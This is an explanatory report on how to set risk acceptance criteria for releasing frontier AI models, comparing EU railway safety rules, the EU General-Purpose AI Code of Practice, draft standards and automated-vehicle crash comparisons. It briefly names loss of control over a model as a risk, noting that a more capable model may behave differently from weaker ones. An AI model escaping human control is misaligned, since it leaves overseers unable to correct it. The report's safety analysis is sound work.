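# Deciding how much risk is acceptable when deploying AI systems with uncertain hazards and no comparable reference system

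## What a risk acceptance criterion is and when one is needed

A risk acceptance criterion is a stated test for judging whether a risk is acceptable. Engineers have long applied such tests to railways, power stations and medical devices before they go into service. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them) face the same question with much less information.

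Suppose a developer has just trained a model, and its testers report that it gives unusually good help with laboratory biology. Some testers think a malicious user could use that help to kill a great many people. Others doubt it, and nobody can give a defensible probability. The developer can release the model to everyone, restrict it (for example, by limiting access to vetted customers or blocking the biology answers), or withhold it.

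Releasing the model means accepting some level of risk, whether or not anyone writes the level down. Suppose the developer weighs the expected benefit of release against the expected harm. If B is the benefit, H is the size of the harm, and p is the probability that release leads to the harm, then release is worthwhile only if p × H < B, or equivalently p < B/H. A developer that thinks the harm is ten thousand times as large as the benefit therefore commits itself, by releasing the model, to the view that p is below 1 in 10,000. It may never have considered that number and may have no evidence for it. Even if the developer rejects this kind of weighing for catastrophes, as many people do, it still makes a similar assumption. If there is any probability of harm at which it would have withheld the model, then by releasing the model it treats the actual probability as lower. The same reasoning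 applies to a restricted release, with different values of p and B. Withholding the model removes the risk from release, though someone might still steal it.

A written criterion at least gives other people something to dispute.

### The terms

Harm is injury or damage to people, property, society or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. In the example, the deaths are the harm and the model's ability to guide dangerous laboratory work is the hazard. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures are in place. In the example, some risk remains after the developer blocks the biology answers because some users will find a way round the block. A release decision is about residual risk because that is the risk the public will bear.

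Standards define "risk" differently. ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its overall structure from ISO 31000 but prefers Guide 51 for content, arguing that protecting human life comes first for frontier AI. That seems the right choice for release decisions, because under the ISO 31000 definition a company could list a lost market lead and a mass-casualty event in the same register as effects on its objectives, and a criterion based on that register might let the company trade one off against the other.

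The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out an unusually explicit scheme for accepting risk, which applies to anyone who changes the railway system in an EU member state. It defines risk using the frequency of accidents and incidents, where Guide 51 uses probability. Frequency suits railways, where accidents recur often enough to count, but is harder to apply to an event that has never happened and might happen once. The regulation also defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Under that definition, calling a system safe means claiming that it passes some criterion, and the claim has little content until someone names the criterion.

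"Tolerable" and "acceptable" are often used as synonyms, but a tolerable risk is one that people bear for the sake of a benefit and keep under review, while an acceptable risk is one they judge to need no further reduction. The European Commission does not define "tolerable". It treats a criterion as a way to show that a risk is low enough to need no "immediate action to reduce it further", and the word "immediate" leaves some room to reconsider the risk later. It also classes risks as "broadly acceptable" when they are so small that no additional safety measure would be reasonable. Assessors record the hazards behind these risks and stop analysing them, provided that the risks together stay within a defined proportion of the overall risk. Without this limit, many small risks could add up to a large one that nobody had examined.

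An AI developer that calls a risk acceptable is claiming that it has finished reducing it. If it calls the risk only tolerable, it owes the public continued monitoring after release and a readiness to change course.

### Where the criterion sits in the process

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The organisation sets the risk acceptance criterion during planning, before anyone has assessed the system, and applies it to the results of the analysis during evaluation. If the risk does not meet the criterion, the organisation adds safety measures and assesses the system again.

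The main reason to set the criterion before testing is that people tend to adjust their standards to fit results they have already seen. Suppose a developer tests first and finds that novices who use the model complete 30% more steps of a laboratory protocol than novices who do not. With a launch date close and no written criterion, the developer will probably consider 30% acceptable, and it might have accepted 50% too. The criterion also determines what the testers have to measure. A limit on expected deaths requires a chain of estimates from the model's answers to an attack and its victims, whereas a limit on what the model can do requires tests of ability. A developer that tests before it has a criterion may end up with results that it cannot compare with any criterion.

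A criterion can still change over time. Risk management is iterative, and new knowledge can be a good reason to revise the criterion. A change is easier to trust when the organisation announces it before the next assessment and can give a reason besides the fact that the last system failed to meet the old one.

Not every change needs the full treatment. Under the railway regulation the "proposer", usually the company making the change, first asks whether the change affects safety at all. If it does not, the process stops there. If it does, the proposer judges whether the change is significant, using six considerations:

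- how bad a credible worst case would be;
- how novel the change is, both for the industry and for the organisation making it;
- how complex it is;
- whether anyone can monitor it throughout its life and intervene;
- whether anyone can reverse it;
- how it adds up with other recent changes that each seemed insignificant.

The list transfers to AI fairly well. Suppose the developer in the example publishes its model for anyone to download. The worst case is mass death, and nobody can monitor or recall the copies. Offering the model only through the developer's own servers makes monitoring and reversal much easier, but the model is just as novel. The last consideration matters for a developer that ships frequent small updates, each of which looks harmless compared with the one before.

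Even on railways, it is hard to distinguish significant changes from insignificant ones. In June 2026 the Commission told member states that the rules need clearer definitions of the two, according to *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026), a report of the meeting by the Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen.

### Three grounds for accepting a risk

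For a significant change, the regulation offers the proposer three risk acceptance principles, meaning three kinds of ground on which to accept a risk.

The proposer can apply a code of practice, a written set of rules that controls specific hazards when applied correctly. If a recognised and relevant code covers a hazard and the proposer follows it, the risk counts as acceptable without further analysis. The proposer can also compare the new system with a reference system, a similar system that works under similar conditions and has proven acceptably safe in use. The new system must then be at least as safe as the reference system. The third option is explicit risk estimation, in which the proposer estimates how often the harm would occur and how bad it would be, combines the two, and compares the result with a criterion from EU legislation or national rules. The estimate may be quantitative,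 qualitative or both.

The proposer applies these principles hazard by hazard, so one train may rely on all three. A new train might have brakes that follow an established code, doors copied from a fleet already in service, and obstacle-detection software with no precedent. The regulation does not rank codes against comparison, and the independent body that checks the work may not impose a principle on the proposer. Explicit estimation is compulsory for any hazard that neither a code nor a reference system covers, but the proposer need not estimate a risk that one of those has already made acceptable.

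A reference system or code often fits only partly, and the regulation covers such cases. If the new doors close with more force than the old ones, the proposer must show that passengers are still at least as safe, by finding another reference system, applying a code or estimating the risk. If it cannot, it must identify further safety measures to address the difference. A proposer that departs from a code must also show that the result is at least as safe.

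A proposer who uses codes or comparisons can rely on a judgement that other people have already made about how much risk is too much. Estimation provides no such precedent, so someone has to state the limit outright, and has to do so where experience is lacking. The regulation also requires the estimate to be accurate enough to give "a robust basis for decision-making", and minor changes in the input assumptions must not lead to significantly different safety requirements. If one expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million, and neither can show the other to be wrong, the safety requirements will depend on which expert the proposer believes. So the scheme sends the least familiar hazards to estimation, but some of them cannot be estimated well enough to meet the regulation's conditions, and the scheme has no fourth principle for those cases. On railways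 the default then favours the existing system, because the process ends only when the proposer has demonstrated compliance with every requirement necessary to accept the risks.

This scheme is still the law, and ERA's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment*, the EU railway agency's page on the method, still presents the 2013 regulation as the one that applies. The Commission amended the regulation in 2015, rewriting the rules on explicit estimation. According to *European railway safety legislation*, from the British rail regulator ORR, the amendment also replaced the earlier "risk acceptance criteria" for technical systems with "harmonised design targets", which are limits on how often a function may fail. A revision has begun, but the three principles will probably survive it. Transportstyrelsen reports that on 24 June 2026 the member states' committee backed by consensus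 a draft mandate for the agency to review this and related methods. In the agency's preparatory paper, *CSM Review vision document*, Michiels and Spanhoff (2025) want clearer wording and perhaps a wider scope, but they propose no change to the assessment process itself. They also concede that, after twenty years of legislation meant to move railways from following rules to assessing risks, the sector still struggles to do it in practice, and an industry with fewer precedents should not expect to find it easier.

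### Three separate difficulties

People who call a technology too new for ordinary safety assessment may mean that no code covers it, that nothing like it is in service, or that nobody knows what could go wrong or how likely it is. Any of these can be true without the others.

Suppose a railway wants to adopt a track repair method that has no written rules but that a neighbouring railway has used for years. The neighbour's record can serve as a reference system, and the hazards of a bad repair are familiar. A pressure vessel of a shape nobody has built before has no comparable reference system, but established design rules may still cover every way it could burst, and engineers can measure the strength of the steel.

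A remaining difficulty is that a comparison can cover only the hazards someone has thought of. Refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from around 1930 in place of ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which are poisonous. A sound comparison would have approved CFCs, because they did better than the older gases on every hazard people then had in mind. Nobody considered damage to the ozone layer until the 1970s. The railway regulation has the same limit. Proposers must identify all "reasonably foreseeable" hazards, and their final declaration covers the hazards they identified. In other cases, the hazard is known but its probability is not. Engineers who find that a dam stands near a geological fault with no record of movement can describe the possible flood in detail and still be unable to say how likely it is.

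Distinguishing these problems helps because they have different remedies. A committee can write a missing code, and after years of service a new system can become a reference system for the next one, but neither establishes the probability of an event that has not yet happened.

A frontier AI model can have all three difficulties at once. In their review, Ziosi and colleagues find that most risk management standards specific to AI predate frontier AI and address narrow systems built for particular tasks. Newer documents exist, such as the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but a document called a code of practice may not control specific hazards in the railway sense. The developer's previous model is the obvious candidate for a reference system, but the new model differs from it most in the abilities that cause concern. The hazards are also uncertain, because what a frontier model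 can do depends on how users prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other software they build around it. Ziosi and colleagues also find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. With more effort, developers could already draw up much better lists, but they still could not assign reliable probabilities to the scenarios.

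Not every hazard of a frontier model has all three difficulties. A chat service might leak its customers' personal data, for instance, but so might any online service, and the developer can judge that hazard against established security standards and many comparable systems. If the developer with the biology results took its hazards one at a time, as the railway regulation does, it could probably settle many of them using existing standards or comparisons. The possible help with mass killing would remain unsettled, because there is no proven code to follow, no similar system to compare and no probability that the developer's own testers can agree on.

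## Codes of practice as a ground for accepting risk

The developer with the worrying biology results has documents it could follow, including one called a code of practice. Following that code could justify a release only if the code meets the requirements for replacing a risk assessment.

### What the railway rules demand of a code

The European Commission sets three conditions for codes of practice in its railway regulation. The railway industry must widely recognise the code or, if it does not, the proposer must justify the code and get the independent assessors to accept it. The code must also be relevant to the hazard, which successful use in similar cases is enough to show. The assessors must be able to see the code on request. The EU's technical specifications for railways can serve as codes if they are relevant to the hazard. National rules that a member state has formally notified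 can also serve as codes if they meet all three conditions.

Once a suitable code has made a risk acceptable, the proposer records the use of the code as a safety requirement for the new system. If codes cover every hazard, the proposer only has to check that the codes are relevant, identify any departures from them and document what it did. An independent body still assesses the result. If a code cannot make the risk from a hazard acceptable, the proposer has to find further measures through comparison or estimation.

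A proposer whose hazards are all covered by codes of practice therefore never estimates a probability or chooses a risk limit. This large concession rests on an argument about experience.

### Why following a code can be enough

In 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state adopted boiler rules in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code for wider use in 1915. Its authors could draw on decades of explosions when they wrote rules for plates, joints and safety valves. An engineer who relies on such a code today is reasoning roughly as follows:

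1. The code records how earlier systems failed and what prevented those failures.
2. Systems built to the code have had a safety record that society accepts.
3. The new system resembles those systems in everything that affects the hazard.
4. The builder has applied the code correctly.
5. So the new system will be about as safe with respect to that hazard, and its risk is acceptable.

The railway conditions roughly follow these premises. Wide recognition is some evidence of a good record, because an industry has reason to drop a code that keeps failing. Relevance depends on how closely the new system resembles those the code has been used for. The assessors check that the proposer has applied the code properly.

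If nobody has built anything like the new system, a code of practice has no past failures to draw on and no safety record to support it. Relying on a code also assumes that the new system resembles those the code was written for, and this assumption is more treacherous because it can be wrong without anyone noticing. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, had a pressurised cabin stronger than British airworthiness rules required. The rules covered the hazard of a cabin bursting under pressure, but they did not allow for the metal weakening as repeated flights stretched and relaxed it. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954 after their cabins weakened in this way.

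The novelty of an AI system undermines every premise except the one about correct application. A developer can follow every line of a code of practice, and an auditor can confirm this, but if the code has no relevant track record, that compliance is very weak evidence about the risk.

Deliberate misuse makes a code of practice harder to rely on for AI systems than for boilers. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will study the safeguards and try another route. A measure that worked against last year's users may therefore fail against this year's, even if the model has not changed.

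### The EU Code, step by step

The obvious candidate for frontier AI is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the EU Code"), published in July 2025. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", roughly those large enough to affect the public or the market across the EU. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Act vague about how to do this in practice and sees the EU Code as a way to spell out the processes. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the EU Code is voluntary, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way for providers to show compliance.

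*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the rules on accepting risk in Commitment 4 of its Safety and Security chapter. Suppose the developer with the biology results has signed the code.

The developer first divides biological risk into tiers. It must define them by what a model can do, although it may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached, so that further gains in ability can move it into a new tier. The developer might define a low tier for a model that explains textbook biology, a middle tier for one that helps novices complete noticeably more steps of a dangerous protocol, and a high tier for one that lets a novice finish the protocol. If the new model is in the middle tier, the high tier meets the requirement for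 an unreached tier.

The developer also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The signatories' joint taskforce has considered combining companies' forecasts into an industry view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

Signatories may use another kind of criterion if tiers do not suit a risk, except for the four risks that the chapter singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber attacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

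Next, the developer describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether the biological risk and the model's overall systemic risk are acceptable. It must also justify why using the tiers this way ensures that those risks are acceptable. This is probably the most demanding step, because a tier only describes an ability. To show that the risk is acceptable, the developer also needs an argument about who would use that ability, what the safeguards would stop and how bad the result could be.

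When it applies its criteria, the developer must include a safety margin, a distance between the estimate and the limit that allows for error. As Samwald and colleagues word it, the margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and must take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas:

- the sources of the risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
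- the assessment itself, for example if testers fail to draw out everything the model can do, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
- the safeguards, which someone may circumvent, deactivate or subvert.

In the biology case, users might later connect the model to better tools, the testers might have prompted it badly, and someone might bypass the blocks on its answers. The chapter contains no formula or minimum for the margin, and a suitable size is hard to work out.

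The developer may then develop the model further, use it or release it only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or will foreseeably soon stop being so, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding. Before release, it must also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report must justify the decision in detail, including the margins, and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

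### A duty to set a criterion

Commitment 4 is a serious procedure, but it does not specify an acceptable level of risk or the level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

Suppose a second signatory trains a model with the same biology results as the first company's. The first company decides that a model in the middle tier is acceptable only with strict limits on access. The second draws its line at the high tier and releases its model to everyone. Both have defined measurable tiers, including one their model has not reached, and written a justification. Companies are not entirely free, because the AI Office could still find the second justification inadequate, and signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. But the chapter gives no figure against which an official could judge the justification.

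The rules on estimation do not set an acceptable level of risk either. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may express the result as a word such as "moderate". The chapter also cites the precautionary principle for risks that scientific data cannot yet fully capture, but only to say that signatories should consider trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. It does not require them to accept less risk when they know less.

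Evidence on biological risk suggests that this freedom has practical effects. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document these risks, and that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make their evaluations hard to compare. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly that companies decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. This slightly understates what the EU Code requires, since signatories have to explain how they decided to proceed. Her concern still applies, because the AI Office has to judge each explanation against criteria that the company partly wrote.

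On the railways, following a code of practice is enough to make a risk acceptable. The EU Code instead requires signatories to decide for themselves whether a risk is acceptable. In railway terms, this is a form of explicit risk estimation, based partly on tiers of capability.

### How the EU Code fares on the railway conditions

The EU Code is fairly well recognised. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, the notable exception, announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, according to *AI Act* by the law firm UGGC Avocats.

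The EU Code is also public, so assessors can read it. It is less settled whether outsiders can check how a company has applied it. Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to their safety frameworks and let independent evaluators examine their models, with some exceptions. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about how qualified and independent these evaluators need to be.

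The EU Code falls short on relevance. For most hazards it prescribes "appropriate" safeguards and gives examples, such as filtering a model's outputs or limiting access to vetted users. These may well work, but there is no body of similar cases in which following the chapter demonstrably kept the risk of mass killing at an acceptable level. The chapter is too recent, and the most capable models keep changing.

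The security rules come closer to a code in the railway sense. They address a specific hazard, the theft or unauthorised release of a model, and an appendix lists particular protective measures. A signatory that departs from one of these must put in place an alternative that achieves the same objective, much as the railway rules ask of a proposer that departs from a code. Companies have protected valuable data from thieves for decades, so these measures have some experience behind them, although perhaps not against the most capable attackers. (The chapter also has lighter duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, but those rest on comparison.)

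Even full compliance with the EU Code would not establish that the remaining risk is acceptable, as compliance with a railway code does. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says signatories gain a "presumption of conformity" with the law. Under the chapter's own statement of objectives, however, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Either way, the presumption would concern only a company's legal duties.

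### The draft European standard

*AI Risk Management* (2026), known as prEN 18228, is a second candidate. The joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, drafted it to support the AI Act. The draft uses Guide 51's definition of risk and counts interference with fundamental rights as a harm, alongside injury to health.

Providers who follow the draft must set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Separate clauses cover the criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and an annex covers the evidence that can support them. The draft defines an acceptable risk as one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". The provider must therefore work out what those values imply for its product, though the draft suggests consulting the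 people affected.

The draft borrows several definitions from the field of medical devices, which uses the same formula. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for those devices, also requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk and leaves the levels to them. But medical devices also have product standards that set limits. IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, allows at most 10 microamperes of current to leak to a patient in normal operation through a part connected directly to the heart. A manufacturer that meets such a limit can generally treat the corresponding risk as acceptable unless there is evidence to the contrary. Frontier AI has process standards but no equivalent set of product standards.

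The draft also fits frontier models awkwardly. Its process starts from an AI system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which suits a tool for screening job applications better than a model that people can use for almost any task. Providers must consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the draft equates with currently accepted good practice. There may be very little accepted practice for a new kind of hazard.

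In late 2026 the document is still a draft. CEN opened it for comment in May, and DIN, the German standards institute, took comments from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 March 2027. Some objections may not shape the first edition, because CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards in which a draft with a positive result at the comment stage needs no formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. This draft may not follow that procedure, since a related standard on quality management went to a formal vote that closed in June, according to CEN's listing, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

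The committee now has less reason to hurry, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, under amendments summarised in Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026). In November the European Ombudsman also called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

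The international standard ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on applying the general risk management process of ISO 31000 to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, which must include criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks. Neither standard specifies how much risk is acceptable. An auditor can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers how the company manages AI, not the safety of any particular model.

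### Process rules as a first step

Defenders of these documents can reply that process rules are the right place to start when experience is lacking. A committee that set a numerical limit today would largely be guessing, and its guess might be hard to change once it was law and might push developers to measure the wrong thing. Process rules already prevent some bad behaviour. As AI Frontiers emphasises, companies have to decide in advance what risk is acceptable, so they cannot simply choose a limit after seeing their results. Some of the rules also have a record in other fields. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the duty to assign people to oversee, own, monitor and provide assurance on risks, and relates it to best practice in other safety-critical industries.

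This reply makes a convincing case for the order in which to do things, but it does not show that a model released in the meantime carries an acceptable risk. In 1900, a law requiring every boiler owner to write down and justify a plate thickness would have taught inspectors a good deal, but an owner's compliance would not have been a reason to think the boiler was safe.

To become codes in the technical sense, process rules would have to list specific hazards and prescribe measures that an outsider can check. For biological misuse, a rule might replace "appropriate" safeguards with a requirement that a model withstand a set proportion of attacks by testers the developer did not choose. Developers would also have to test in the same way, so that results from one model could count as evidence about another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has released an example safety framework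 for the EU Code into the public domain, which may help a little as a shared template (METR, 2025).

Someone would then have to find out how well the measures worked. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, argues that incident reports can show where evaluations fell short and help correct the baselines over time. Boiler codes improved this way, but the process is slow for catastrophes. If developers released twenty models under a rule, and each release carried an independent 1 in 7 chance of catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance that no catastrophe followed ((6/7)²⁰ ≈ 0.046). Twenty releases without a catastrophe therefore could not rule out a risk that almost anyone would consider intolerable. A code for catastrophic misuse would have to rely on smaller and more frequent events, such as bypassed safeguards and foiled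 attempts, and on some reason to think that they help predict the larger harm.

The rule would also need to state which models it covers, because a more capable model may no longer resemble the ones that produced the record, just as the Comet did not resemble earlier aircraft in the way that mattered. It could cover models up to a certain level of ability and require a fuller assessment of any beyond it. Someone with the authority would have to judge that the record was good enough, and in doing so would bring a level of acceptable risk into the code.

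Developers could probably reach this stage soonest for model theft, where the measures are already fairly specific. Safeguards against dangerous biology questions might come next, because testers can attack them repeatedly and measure the results. Loss of control looks harder, because any record would come from weaker models, and a more capable model may behave differently.

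## Comparison with a reference system

A developer with no proven code of practice to follow may still avoid estimating a risk if it can find a reference system. The railway rules are fairly strict about what counts as one.

### The four conditions

Under the European Commission's regulation, a reference system must meet at least four conditions:

1. It has already proven in use that its safety level is acceptable, and would therefore still qualify for approval in the country that is making the change.
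2. It has similar functions and interfaces (the points where it interacts with people or other systems).
3. It works under similar operational conditions.
4. It works under similar environmental conditions.

The train builder that copied its doors from an existing fleet would check that the old doors have kept passengers safe, that they connect to the same kind of control system, and that they are used in stations about as crowded and winters about as cold. If so, the risks that the old doors cover count as acceptable, and the builder can take its safety requirements from the old doors' safety analysis or service record.

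The words "still qualify for approval" exclude systems that people accepted under looser standards. A wooden carriage may have run for fifty years without a serious accident, but no regulator would approve it today.

Showing that a system is proven in use also takes more than an absence of accidents. The British regulator ORR expects the proposer to calculate a failure rate from the number of unsafe failures, the number of units in service and their daily hours. For example, 500 door controllers running 18 hours a day for two years accumulate about 6.6 million hours, so two unsafe failures in that time give a rate of one per 3.3 million hours. ORR thinks service history alone is unlikely to be enough for technical systems with very low required failure rates, so the proposer also needs evidence of sound engineering, such as backup components. Developers of AI models would struggle to supply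 this engineering evidence, because they train a model's behaviour rather than design it part by part.

### What "globally" allows

French engineers call a broader version of this idea GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). Simon Burton, then a safety engineer at Bosch, defines it in the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020) as the principle that a new system must be at least as good as any system it replaces. French law on metros and trams uses a very similar principle called GAME, for *globalement au moins équivalent* ("globally at least equivalent"). The official guide is *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), published by STRMTG, the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport. An older STRMTG guide traces the duty to a 2003 decree.

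"Globally" means the system as a whole has to be as safe as the reference system, so a weakness in one part can be acceptable if another part makes up for it. A tram that gives its driver a poorer view to one side might still pass if it has better brakes, or if the operator lowers the speed limit.

However, STRMTG rules out two kinds of trade-off. An operator may not offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as trams hitting pedestrians. STRMTG forbids this because collective accidents are severe and the public is particularly averse to them. The operator also may not count the safety gained when passengers switch from cars. Counting it would inevitably make future metros and trams less safe, since almost any tram looks safe compared with driving.

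The reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect. A metro must be compared with another metro, and the comparison must take into account advances in good practice since the reference entered service. For trams in city streets, STRMTG doubts that a comparable system always exists, because traffic, speeds and road users differ so much from place to place. It calls for explicit risk analysis of innovations that have no reference system, as the EU regulation does.

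### The human driver as a reference

Automated driving has the most obvious reference system of any AI application. Human drivers do the same job on the same roads, and decades of crash records show how well they do it.

A commission appointed by the German transport minister made this comparison a rule in BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Under its rule 2, licensing automated systems is unjustifiable unless they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission called a positive balance of risks. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) is the source of this wording and also reports rule 3, under which technically unavoidable residual risks can be acceptable if the balance is positive. Burton interprets this to mean that a vehicle may do slightly worse than a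 human in some cases if the overall balance stays positive, much as "globally" allows. The transport research centre iMOVE describes the commission's finding more strongly, as an "ethical imperative" to automate if the systems cause fewer accidents, which would make the comparison a reason to deploy as well as a condition for deployment.

The UK chose a more demanding reference than the average driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for British roads to be safer overall than they would otherwise be. A careful and competent driver does not drive drunk or text at the wheel. This standard is harder to measure than the average because crash records do not separate careful drivers from the rest.

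There is now good evidence on the average crash rate of one company, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In the peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driving without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, with human driving on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). They had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (87% to 99%).

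The researchers work for Waymo, but the crash counts come largely from reports that the US regulator requires, so outsiders can check them. The interval for serious injuries is wide because there were few of them. Deaths are even rarer. Koopman and Widen give the US rate as about one death per 74 million miles, so average drivers would cause about 0.77 deaths over Waymo's distance. A fleet with the same death rate would have had about a 46% chance of causing no deaths (e^−0.77 ≈ 0.46). The study therefore supports a claim about injuries where Waymo operates, but not a similar claim about deaths or about another company's cars.

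### Which driver, which crashes and whose risk

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is a prominent critic of relying on this comparison. He and Widen accept that a positive risk balance is necessary, but they do not think it is sufficient, and they suspect it is harder to calculate than it sounds.

Figures for the average driver include drunk drivers, and Koopman (2024) attributes 28% of road deaths to driving under the influence. Suppose average drivers cause 100 deaths over some distance. Without the drunk drivers there would be roughly 72, so a computer that causes 80 over the same distance is safer than the average driver but less safe than the average sober driver. The type of road matters even more, since the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its safest.

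The car itself also affects the comparison. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which a manufacturer makes a car safer by adding automatic emergency braking, then more dangerous by adding a computer driver. The car is still safer than the older cars on the road, so comparing it with them hides the harm done by the computer driver. This may already have happened with a driver-assistance feature. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall, who estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off, although the cars still compared well with the US fleet as a whole.

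Researchers can answer much of this by choosing a better baseline. Kusano and colleagues matched theirs by road type and location. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars in general. The reduction was still 90% against recent models with modern safety equipment, so better equipment probably explains little of the difference. Liability claims partly measure blame, though. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, its operator may owe nothing, so Koopman and Widen want safety figures to include every crash, whoever was at fault. Kusano and colleagues do count crashes regardless of fault.

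The choice of reference driver also matters less when the difference is large. Removing drunk drivers from the comparison group could reverse a 10% improvement but would not reverse an 85% one. The margin would be much smaller at 39%, the lower end of the interval for serious injuries.

Automated vehicles may be safer than human drivers on average and still cause crashes that a competent human would have avoided. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but every person it harms is a child getting on or off a school bus. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman mentions milder, real cases in which robotaxis blocked firehouse driveways, drove into wet concrete, and hit a bus and a utility pole because of software defects. Burton describes a car that is more likely to misidentify highway construction workers, and so to hit them. Such crashes would barely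 affect the average, but he doubts that courts or the public would tolerate them. Likewise, a human driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot cite forty years of careful driving as a defence.

People who favour early deployment reply that human drivers go on killing people while engineers perfect the technology. For this reason Kalra and Groves, who modelled the choice in a 2017 RAND report, argued for introducing automated cars once they are even 10% safer than human drivers. Their argument seems right about whether to have the fleet at all, but it does not justify leaving a known defect in place when a repair is cheap, since a regulator can order the repair without banning the cars.

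In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a critic who thinks a drug trial with as many deaths as AI driving would surely have been stopped. But drug trial monitors usually judge deaths against a control group, and human drivers are the closest thing to one for AI drivers.

Koopman and Widen have another objection that is harder to answer. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a bad update or a citywide power cut could cause many severe crashes at once. Human drivers rarely fail together. Forecasts from past crashes usually assume that failures are independent, but a fleet could have an excellent record until many of its cars failed at once.

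The remaining dispute is about who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives on balance, but the pedestrians have reason to object. Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that software can shift risk this way during ordinary driving. For example, a car passing a cyclist can leave more room for the cyclist or for oncoming traffic. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) examines the same conflict between people in automated vehicles and people in human-driven ones. According to Koopman and Widen, a 2020 report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if total harm falls.

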